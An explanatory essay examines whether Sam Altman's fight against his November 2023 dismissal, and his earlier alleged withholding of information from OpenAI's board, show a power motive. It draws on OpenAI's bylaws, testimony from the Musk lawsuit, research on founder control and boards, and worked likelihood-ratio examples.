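# Resistance to board oversight as evidence of an AI leader's power motive

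## OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. All sides accept these facts but disagree about why this happened, and in particular about whether Altman has a power motive. A power motive is a lasting wish to control others and to be free of their control, beyond what a person's other aims require.

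Whether a leader wants power matters especially at OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders started the organisation partly because they worried about what would happen if any one person or for-profit company controlled AI. Nobody can observe a motive, so outsiders can only look at what people did, wrote and said under oath, and at what the rules allowed them to do.

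### A charity in charge of a business

A board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves daily management to the staff. Board oversight is the directors' ability to stay informed, ask questions, refuse approval and dismiss the chief executive. The legal power to dismiss a chief executive or a director is called a removal right.

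In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who elect them. Shareholders who dislike the board's choice of chief executive can vote in a different board. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to a charitable purpose, and the outsider who can hold them accountable is usually the state's attorney general rather than an investor.

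OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, dedicates its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes and bars any director or private person from profiting from its income or assets. On the form, OpenAI described its goal as research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of the company's later restructuring, quotes another wording of the purpose: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The critics conclude that the directors owe a special duty to the public as the charity's beneficiaries, and they address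 the letter to the officials who can enforce that duty.

The charity soon needed more money than donors would give. By 2017, Michigan Public reports, the founders were convinced they had to set up a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), outside investors got a share of future profits, up to a capped total, but no vote on how management ran the company. The cap is why the arm was called "capped-profit". Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes.

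Lawyers call this arrangement nonprofit control, meaning that a charity's board governs the company that does the commercial work. As a result, Microsoft had no seat on the board and no legal means of stopping the directors from dismissing the chief executive, even after investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The structure lasted until the recapitalisation of October 2025, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

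### Six directors and the rule for removing them

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside and held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders needed at least one of the employees to vote with them.

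The bylaws, which OpenAI adopted in January 2016 and attached to its California filing, made it easy to remove a director. They also make the directors the corporation's "members", a role roughly like that of shareholders in a company. Only the members can elect or remove a director, and they can remove one at any time, "with or without cause". They can do this without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them sign a written consent, on paper or electronically, to carry the decision at a meeting with every member present. Any four of the six directors could therefore remove the other two and tell them afterwards.

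The bylaws treat this rule separately from the power to dismiss the chief executive, though accounts of the crisis often confuse the two. A chief executive is an officer, and officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", subject to any employment contract. The board could act against an officer at a meeting if every director received at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. It could also act without a meeting, but only if every director consented in writing. As a director, Altman would have had two days' notice of any meeting and could have blocked action without one by withholding his consent.

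A majority could get around this by acting in the right order. Four directors could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing, without notice. The remaining four would then be the whole board, and their unanimous written consent would be enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. This explains how a board could lawfully dismiss a chief executive who was also a director without warning him. It does not prove that the directors followed this sequence, and as members they could have amended the 2016 bylaws in the intervening years.

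On paper, the board had almost complete oversight of OpenAI. Every director could examine the corporation's books for purposes related to the role, and the president ran the business "subject to control of the Board". No shareholder could vote the directors out. This structure also meant that nobody outside the board had chosen them, and that they had no voters to appeal to if the staff and investors turned against them.

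### From dismissal to return

The dates follow Californian time.

- Friday 17 November: Around noon the board told Altman on a video call that he was out, minutes before telling the world. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board took the chair away from Brockman but meant to keep him as an executive. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.
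- Saturday 18 November: Talks began about bringing Altman back.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November: By the morning Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and 745 of some 770 employees eventually signed it. Sutskever was one of them, and he apologised in public for his part in the dismissal.
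- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. (It was already 22 November on the East Coast, which is why accounts give both dates.) Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct.

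Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left. No court or regulator had overturned the dismissal. The directors used their right to remove Altman and then agreed to reinstate him, a reversal that can't be explained by the bylaws.

### What the lawsuit made public and what it left undecided

The public knew very little of the background at the time. The law firm Foley & Lardner, writing during the inquiry, called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague", since the board had offered only its statement about candour. For the next two years the public depended largely on interviews with those involved and on reporters' unnamed sources.

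A lawsuit over a different dispute changed this. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, first in California state court and then in federal court, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. Fortune (2026) reported that two claims remained by the time of the trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first means using property for something other than the charitable purpose to which it was committed, and the second means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had since founded.

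The procedure in Musk's lawsuit matters more for the events of 2023 than the claims do. Each side in an American civil case can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions. Much of this material reaches the public through rulings and exhibits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* gives an early example from January 2026. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to throw out Musk's fraud allegations and quoted a private note of Brockman's from 2017: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". No outsider could have read such a note in 2023, although Brockman wrote it, not Altman, and it concerns a dispute six years older than the dismissal.

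The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ran for three weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it included hundreds of pieces of evidence. Musk and Nadella testified in person. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the court heard a video deposition on 6 May from Murati, a central figure in the five days. Other disclosures included Brockman's work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (SFist, 2026).

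This record is better evidence than what came before, though it is uneven. Unlike a reporter's anonymous source, a witness under oath risks prosecution for lying, and the messages from 2017 and 2023 date from before anyone was preparing for a trial. But a sworn witness can still misremember or favour one side. The lawyers also chose exhibits to win an argument about a charity's money, and they raised the crisis of November 2023 only where it helped their side.

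The case ended on 18 May 2026. A jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, as Associated Press' *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported. If she had ruled for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman.

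The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not vindicate anyone on any point that bears on Altman's character, though both camps have since talked as if it did. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors applied only a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. The verdict form, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), shows that they answered the questions about timing and never got to the allegations. They also did not consider Musk's claim that he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the directors noticed in 2023. The verdict is, if anything, evidence about Musk's state of mind, because a finding that he sued too late implies that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he went to court.

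Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. No ruling from the Ninth Circuit is known. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported in July that Musk had won an order that could bring his separate antitrust claims before the same judge. Even a complete victory on appeal would only reopen the argument over what OpenAI's leaders owed to the charity and its donors. No pending case requires a court to decide why Altman fought his dismissal.

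Altman's motive has to be inferred, and people who accept all the facts above draw three different conclusions. Some think he fought the dismissal because he wanted to run OpenAI with nobody able to overrule him. Others think he fought it because he believed the directors were about to wreck the organisation and its mission. A third group thinks his wishes decided little, because employees and investors with a great deal to lose would have forced the board to give way whatever he wanted.

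## When resisting a board is evidence of wanting power

A chief executive may fight a dismissal out of ambition, out of belief in the mission, or under pressure from staff and investors, so the fight alone does little to show which of the three explains what happened in November 2023. Some other kinds of conduct distinguish them better, especially conduct that is rare among leaders with no special appetite for power.

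### Power as an end and as a means

The most important words in the definition of a power motive are "beyond what a person's other aims require", because anyone who wants to build something large needs some control over other people's work. An executive who wants control only as a means would give it up once someone else could serve the aim equally well, while one who wants it for its own sake would keep it or demand a lot in return for giving it up.

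The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue their own vision of the business (cited in *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman's 2023 study of founders who lose the top job). If they are right, a founder can insist on complete control of a company without having a power motive.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two by observation. In each of ten rounds, one player, the principal, held the right to run a project and could either keep it or pass it to a second player, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project and decided how much effort to spend on it. Effort cost money and raised the chance of success. The principal had to state the minimum effort she would require from the agent to give up the right. At that threshold,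 keeping control and giving it away should be worth the same to her, and each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and odds. Later the experimenters offered the same people those lotteries again, without mentioning the game, and measured what guaranteed sum each lottery was worth to them.

On average, people valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the lottery from keeping control. They would have valued the two equally if control had no value of its own. Instead, they kept control even when delegating would have given them a lottery they valued more. Most players did this, and those who did it in one round tended to do it in others. The gap between the two values grew with the sums at stake, and it was larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which is when control has the least practical use.

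A mild preference for control is therefore normal, and finding one in a chief executive would be unremarkable. It is more useful to ask whether a leader's preference is unusually strong. As in the experiment, its strength could be measured by what the person sacrifices to stay in charge. A laboratory game differs greatly from a boardroom, but the result is harder to dismiss because the premium grew with the stakes.

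Bartling and colleagues connect their finding to two proposed psychological needs, David McClelland's need for power and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's need for autonomy, meaning the absence of control by others. The definition of a power motive covers both, and the two are rarely distinguishable in boardroom conduct. For example, an executive who gets rid of a hostile director gains influence over the company and also escapes a supervisor.

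Psychologists who study leaders define the power motive more narrowly. According to *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors*, people with a high need for power take pleasure in influencing what others do, feel and believe, and they care about fame and reputation. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* adds that people are not conscious of such motives and cannot report them, so researchers measure them by having people make up stories about pictures. In one sample of about fifty people, *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* found practically no correlation (−0.04) between this unconscious power motive and the conscious one. A leader's statement that he does not want power may therefore be sincere but give outsiders very little evidence about his motives.

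That leaves conduct as the evidence of motive. The management scholar Noam Wasserman also relied on conduct, though for a different reason. Entrepreneurs can state their motives in interviews, but nobody can check those statements against their true beliefs, so in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) he recorded the decisions founders had made.

### Four kinds of resistance

A leader can weaken board oversight in four ways.

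- Keeping the board uninformed: The executive withholds facts, tells different directors different things, or lets them know only when a decision is final. Directors cannot question or refuse something they have not heard about. The OpenAI board's charge that Altman was not "consistently candid" belongs here.
- Shaping who sits on the board: The executive recruits friendly directors, blocks unfriendly ones or tries to push out a critic. The board's formal powers stay the same, but the people who hold them become less willing to use them.
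- Contesting one's own dismissal: The executive bargains, sues, rallies staff and investors, or threatens to take people to a competitor.
- Changing the rules that give the board its authority: The executive obtains a new class of shares, a new charter or a new corporate form, under which the directors can no longer do what they could do before.

An executive who contests a dismissal does so in public and under threat, when almost anyone would have reasons to act, such as pay, reputation, anger or loyalty to colleagues. By contrast, withholding information from the board often begins when nobody is threatening the executive's job, and it can put that job at risk. It also has fewer innocent explanations, though an executive may fear that a director will leak a plan, or may simply be disorganised.

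Rule changes last longest because they also bind future directors. How strongly they suggest a power motive depends heavily on consent. Investors lose nothing if a founder tells them before they buy that their shares will carry few votes. But a founder who removes votes that investors or a charity already had and relied on is taking something from them, even if the change is legal.

### How far one act should move an estimate

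A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an act supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the act if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the act is equally likely either way, so even a dramatic act should not change anyone's mind. The starting odds are the probability that the motive is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds, which can then be converted back into a probability.

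Suppose that 30% of the leaders in some group have a strong power motive, and that a leader contests a dismissal with probability 0.9 if he has the motive and 0.7 if he doesn't. All the figures in this example are invented. The starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.55, so learning that a leader fought his dismissal raises the probability that he has the motive from 30% to 0.55 / 1.55, or about 36%.

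A leader might withhold important information from the directors before anybody has threatened his position. If the probability of this is 0.5 with the motive and 0.15 without it, the ratio is about 3.3, and the original 30% probability of the motive rises to about 59%.

The same results come from counting heads in an imaginary group of 1,000 leaders:

| What the leader did | Of the 300 with the motive | Of the 700 without it | Share of those who did it who have the motive |
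|---|---|---|---|
| Contested a dismissal | 270 | 490 | 270 of 760, about 36% |
| Withheld information before any threat | 150 | 105 | 150 of 255, about 59% |
| Accepted a dismissal without a fight | 30 | 210 | 30 of 240, about 13% |

Leaders in both groups withhold information less often than they contest a dismissal, but withholding is stronger evidence because the difference between the groups is larger. Perhaps more surprisingly, accepting a dismissal would have moved the estimate further than contesting it did. When nearly everyone contests a dismissal, accepting one reveals a good deal about the few leaders who do.

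When a leader has done both things, multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the acts are independent evidence. Among leaders who have the motive, those who withheld information must be no more likely than the others to contest a dismissal, and the same must be true among leaders who lack the motive. If both conditions hold, the combined ratio is about 4.3, which would raise the 30% to about 65%.

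This condition often fails. A leader who thinks the directors are incompetent may both withhold information from them and contest a dismissal, and distrust then explains both acts. In the extreme case, every leader who withholds information would also contest a dismissal, whatever the motive. Once the withholding is known, contesting a dismissal is no further evidence of the leader's motive, and the correct estimate stays at 59%.

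The mistake gets bigger with stronger evidence. If two acts of concealment each had a ratio of 3.3, multiplying the ratios would give about 11 and raise the estimate to 83%. But if the leader concealed the second matter only because disclosing it would have exposed the first, the two acts should count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate should again be 59%.

Outsiders also usually hear about the act from someone else rather than observe it. Suppose a former colleague would allege the withholding with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. The allegation then has a probability of 0.5 if the leader has the motive and 0.29 if he does not. The ratio drops from 3.3 to about 1.7, and the estimate reaches only 42%. If three more people repeat what they heard from that colleague, the estimate should stay at 42%.

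None of this can give the probability that Altman has a strong power motive, because nobody knows the true inputs. It does show which inputs matter. People who argue about his character tend to neglect one of them, the probability that a leader without a strong power motive would have done the same thing. Ordinary companies are the place to look for evidence of how likely that is.

### Founders who lose control

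Boards often replace founders. Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) examined the succession histories of 202 internet firms using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and after other events. Two achievements, finishing the product and raising a round of outside money, sharply raised the chance that a founder would lose the top job. Selling a finished product takes different skills from building it, and new investors usually want a say in who runs the business.

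Wasserman (2012) gave broader figures in *When Founders are Replaced*, a talk at Stanford. A little more than four years after founding, half of the founders in his data were no longer chief executive, and boards had initiated 73% of these changes. He did not say how many of the founders replaced by boards fought back, so the 73% does not support the invented 0.7 for contesting a dismissal, even though the two numbers are close.

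Wasserman described which founders are likely to resist. A founder who is failing may feel hurt but still accept that the change is necessary. One who has just delivered a product and won investors' approval is, in his words, "the last person" who will be open to the message. Altman was in that position in November 2023, with the world's best-known AI product and $13 billion from Microsoft behind the company. For a leader like that, 0.7 may be too low. If the true figure were 0.85, contesting the dismissal would raise the estimate only from 30% to 31%.

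Some leaders, though, leave when they could have stayed. Aran and Pollman collected cases of founders who resigned under pressure although they held large or even controlling blocks of votes. Poor results, legal trouble, angry employees, bad publicity and personal difficulties all contributed. They concede that the frequency is hard to quantify, so their work does not supply a rate either. It does show that contesting is a choice, even for people with the votes to win, and how much circumstances affect that choice. Angry employees can help push a founder out, but at OpenAI almost all employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

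Founders also give up a lot to stay in charge. Wasserman surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-science startups between 2005 and 2012. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of them, and insiders held most of the board seats in 21%. He gave each company one point if a founder was chief executive and another if insiders controlled the board. He then compared each company's score with its valuation at its latest financing, using repeated surveys of the same companies to control for fixed differences between them.

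Wasserman reports that each additional point went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. His coefficients actually mean that a company with one point fewer was worth 17% to 22% more, so each additional point went with a valuation about 15% to 18% lower. He acknowledges that the direction of cause is unclear. Some founders refuse investors to keep control, and others keep control because no one wanted to invest. Only founders who turned down a real offer have given evidence of how much they value control.

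One such founder started Steria, a French computer-services company. He wanted to be "master of his own destiny" and resisted taking on co-founders, refused outside capital and kept the equity to himself. He stayed chief executive, and the company grew much more slowly. Lew Cirne made the opposite choices at Wily Technology, a software company he founded in 1997. Within two years he had given investors three of the five board seats, and the board replaced him. His successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne then started another company, New Relic, funded it himself for as long as he could, and made sure he controlled the board.

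Cirne's second company may be evidence of a power motive, but it may equally be a reaction to losing something he had built. Aran and Pollman describe the same lesson spreading through the industry. Founders heard how Apple had pushed out Steve Jobs, and many of them negotiated for shares with extra votes. A leader's efforts to protect himself are therefore weaker evidence of a power motive if a board has already dismissed him.

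### Why some leaders get to keep control

The structures that protect founders have spread quickly, and human nature is unlikely to have changed as fast. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) covers the boards of 7,780 venture-backed startups from 2002 to 2017. Control usually passes from the founders to the investors. Executives control the board in 47% of companies at the first financing. By the second, independent directors hold the deciding votes in the 36% of companies where neither side has a majority. By the fourth, investors control 62% of boards.

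This pattern weakened over the period. Among companies that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round. Among those that first raised money in 2013, investors controlled about 25%, and founders' control had almost doubled. Ewens and Malenko attribute the shift to founders' greater bargaining power, because investors had more money to place and founders could choose among them. They also used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service in 2006 as a natural experiment. The service let some kinds of startup rent computers instead of buying them, so those startups needed less capital, and investors became less likely to control their boards than boards in other industries.

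So when founders could get more control, more of them had it. That fits a widespread wish for control, of the kind Bartling and colleagues measured, but it is little evidence about any individual founder. A leader who holds more power than others in the industry may want it more, or may just have been in a stronger bargaining position.

Unequal voting rights also became more common in public companies. Aran and Pollman report that only 3% of companies going public in 2004, the year Google did, had two classes of shares with unequal votes. By 2017–2019, founders controlled 19% of newly public companies through such shares. Palantir, a data-analysis company, went further and created special shares, held through a trust, that guarantee its founders at least 49.99% of the votes. Unequal shares are too common to be strong evidence, by themselves, that a leader wants power.

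Lasting control is still rare when all founders are counted, not just the successful ones. In *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2018) began with more than 18,000 startups and examined 652 that had gone public. A founder was chief executive at 41% of these when they went public and at 21% three years later. They call control "strong" if the founder is chief executive and the founders together have at least 30% of the votes. Only about 7% of founders had strong control when their company went public, and 2.5% still had it after three years. For a founder taking a first investment, the chance of ever reaching that position was about 0.4%.

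Most founders, then, accept terms under which somebody can remove them, because they need the money. This research is harder to apply to OpenAI, whose investors put in billions but had no vote. They therefore lacked investors' usual check on a chief executive, and the directors who could dismiss him had no capital to withhold.

### Choosing one's own supervisors

It is extremely common for chief executives to influence who sits on their boards, though it can look suspicious. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models mathematically how this influence arises. In the model, the existing directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill empty seats. The chief executive's bargaining strength comes from how able he seems compared with possible replacements. If the directors think he is much better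 than the alternatives, they will accept new members who are friendlier to him in order to keep him. The new board is then less independent and watches him less closely.

The model contains no data, but it is useful here because it doesn't assume a power-hungry executive. It assumes only that a chief executive would rather keep the job than lose it, and that success gives the executive more bargaining power over the board. In a later survey of the evidence, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) concluded that real boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power over the existing directors.

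To study how chief executives use their influence over who joins the board, Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, followed 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991. They compared the backgrounds of new directors with those of the chief executive and the existing board. New directors tended to resemble whichever of the two was more powerful. Chief executives who were more similar to their boards also tended to receive more generous pay.

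Directors, like chief executives, choose people like themselves when they can, and nobody takes that as proof that directors crave power. An executive's preference for congenial board members is therefore weak evidence of a power motive, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Trying to remove a particular director because she criticised the company should count for more, because it is rarer and harder to explain as a preference for familiar people. It should count for even more if the executive misled other directors to do it, since that also keeps the board uninformed. The removal attempt and the deception overlap, which is a reason to treat them as one strong piece of evidence rather than two.

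The research on founders and boards gives no rate for withholding information itself, so the 0.15 in the worked example is a guess, and the result depends on it. If a quarter of leaders without the motive keep important matters from their boards, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate falls to about 46%.

### Agents and stewards

The starting figure of 30% is also open to dispute, and that dispute goes back to two theories of managers. Agency theory treats managers as agents who run a business for others, usually the shareholders, but whose own interests may differ. Its remedy is supervision by a board that is independent of the manager. Stewardship theory describes managers who share the organisation's goals and serve them best when they are free to act. Someone who accepts agency theory will start out more suspicious of any chief executive than someone who thinks most managers are stewards.

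Agency theorists think the chief executive should not also chair the board, while stewardship theorists would combine the two jobs. Donaldson and Davis, in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, tested this advice against shareholders' returns. Their results did not support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory.

That finding is about returns, so it is not evidence about motives. An executive who loves power may also run a company very well and give shareholders no cause to complain. Agency theory has a similar limit. It warns about self-interest of many kinds, including the desire for money, comfort and job security, so evidence that a chief executive behaved selfishly is not by itself evidence that he wanted power. In 1997 Davis and Donaldson, with David Schoorman, moved away from a single model of managers and argued that the manager's psychology and the organisation's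 situation determine which theory fits.

Both theories can explain why a leader would fight dismissal. A self-interested agent does so to keep the job, and a steward does so if he thinks the directors are damaging the organisation. The theories differ on succession and information. A steward who loses a dispute should be content with a successor who would serve the same goals, while an agent who wants power would object to any successor who thinks independently. A steward also has little reason to withhold information from directors as long as he believes they share his goals.

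That last condition matters at an organisation like OpenAI. A steward in an ordinary company serves the shareholders, who can tell him what they want. A chief executive under nonprofit control serves a purpose written in a charter, and the directors are its legal guardians. If he decides that he understands the purpose better than they do, he can deceive them and still regard himself as its faithful steward. He may not want power for its own sake, but he would be as hard to supervise as someone who did, which is a reason to treat his motive and whether the board should worry as separate questions.

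### Giving up control that nobody can take

The best evidence against a strong power motive would be a leader giving up real control when doing so would leave him worse off and nobody could force him to. Leaders seldom do this, and the cases that come close show why each condition is necessary.

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, hired Eric Schmidt, an experienced executive, to be chief executive in the early 2000s. They stayed closely involved, and when the company went public they kept shares with extra votes. Aran and Pollman note that the founders had about 38% of the votes then and 57% a year later. After a decade Schmidt returned the post to Page. The founders gave up a title and some daily authority, which is some evidence against a power motive, but they kept the power to take both back.

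Other examples are weak evidence of how a leader feels about power because the leader was under pressure to give way. Most of the founders in *Ousted* who resigned with their votes intact were facing a crisis that staying would have made worse, so leaving was in their interest whatever they felt about power. A concession that a leader makes during a fight to get something else is weak evidence for the same reason.

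Cost is harder to judge, because giving up control can make a founder much richer. In another talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman reported that founders who kept both the top job and control of the board owned stakes worth 52% as much as those of founders who had given up both. A founder who gives up control for a fortune shows that he will trade it for enough money, which is some evidence against a strong power motive, but giving it up at a financial loss is stronger evidence.

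Gestures that require little sacrifice deserve the least weight. In *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, people chose leaders for their own group and for a rival one. Those with a higher power motive chose differently for the two groups, depending on how useful a candidate would be for gaining influence. The researchers concluded that the motive is not tied to one style of behaviour, though they allowed for other explanations. If they are right, people who want power will share it or praise oversight when doing so helps them gain influence.

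A leader who accepts a board with the power to dismiss him gives up little until the directors use that power. If he then leaves even though he could have won a fight to stay, that is strong evidence against a power motive. If he fights, his conduct before the dismissal is better evidence of his motive than the fight itself, because most successful founders would probably fight too.

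## The case that Altman wanted unchecked authority

People who think Altman wanted unchecked authority rely mainly on what he did before November 2023, while his job still seemed safe. They accuse him of keeping the directors from supervising him. In a video deposition shown to the jury at the Musk trial, Toner said the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior", not any single event. The pattern concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

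McCauley's sworn account, which Piedmont Exedra covered, is much the same. She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives, and said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events". When she joined the board in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic about nonprofit control, which she saw as a structure built to resist investors. But that structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

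Dishonesty could amount to a kind of power because directors who meet occasionally learn about a company mostly from the people who run it. Their right to remove those people is of little use until they discover that something is wrong.

Toner and McCauley have said less about why Altman behaved this way, and the phrases quoted here do not describe a power motive. After stepping down in November 2023, Toner wrote on X that the decision to fire Altman was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Fortune (2023). In an article for The Economist the following year, she and McCauley blamed "the pressure of profit incentives" for the failure of OpenAI's self-governance.

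Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people for an article in The New Yorker in April 2026. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, the AI industry blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their conclusion that Altman has "a relentless will to power", unusual even among technology tycoons. Farrow and Marantz attribute this judgement to most of their interviewees, so readers can't trace it to particular witnesses. Mowshowitz thinks that each of Altman's lies looks minor but that the pattern is clear, and that the goal is to keep people "thinking and doing whatever you need them to be thinking and doing".

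Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are". When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

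### What the directors say they did not know

Toner gave her first long public account on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, accusing Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. She repeated this under oath, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

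Altman appears to accept the fact but not the criticism. He replied that OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT, that the model behind it had already been available for about eight months, and that he had often discussed release plans with the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that tests her claims one by one, quotes this reply and cites some supporting evidence from The Atlantic, which reported that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week and that the highest guess was 100,000. The post concludes that the launch would be a clear case of misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and it reports no public sign of one.

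A chief executive gains little power by hiding a product that he expects few people to notice. The launch seems to be better evidence of how little the directors expected to be told, since Toner also testified that she was "used to" the board not being informed.

Toner's second example is the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned. She said he never told the board he owned it, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

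The blog post found no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. He told a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI," which is a narrower claim. He may have said more to the directors in private, but Toner has not published any such statement. Even if she is right, the charge is that he hid a possible financial conflict, which is different from wanting control. Altman also disclosed at least one larger conflict. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified about a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on the seventh day of the trial, the two men told the board about their interest and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy about the deal, which she called "super out of left field". She has four children with Musk, so she was hardly a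 neutral witness, but her account of the disclosure helps Altman.

More seriously, Microsoft released a version of OpenAI's technology in India without completing a required safety review. The New Yorker reported that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and that McCauley found out when an employee pulled her aside as she left the meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "completely ignored". Toner also testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version without approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the model as GPT-4 and calls the release one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

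Zvi's discussion of the incident includes no reply from Altman. The breach was Microsoft's, so the accusation against Altman depends on whether he knew about it when he briefed the directors. If he did, he left out something a board with a safety mission would obviously want to know. He may have done so to keep them from intervening, or to avoid delivering bad news.

### Statements about safety reviews

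OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, to examine potentially risky models before release. On the podcast, Toner said Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. She gave no details at the time.

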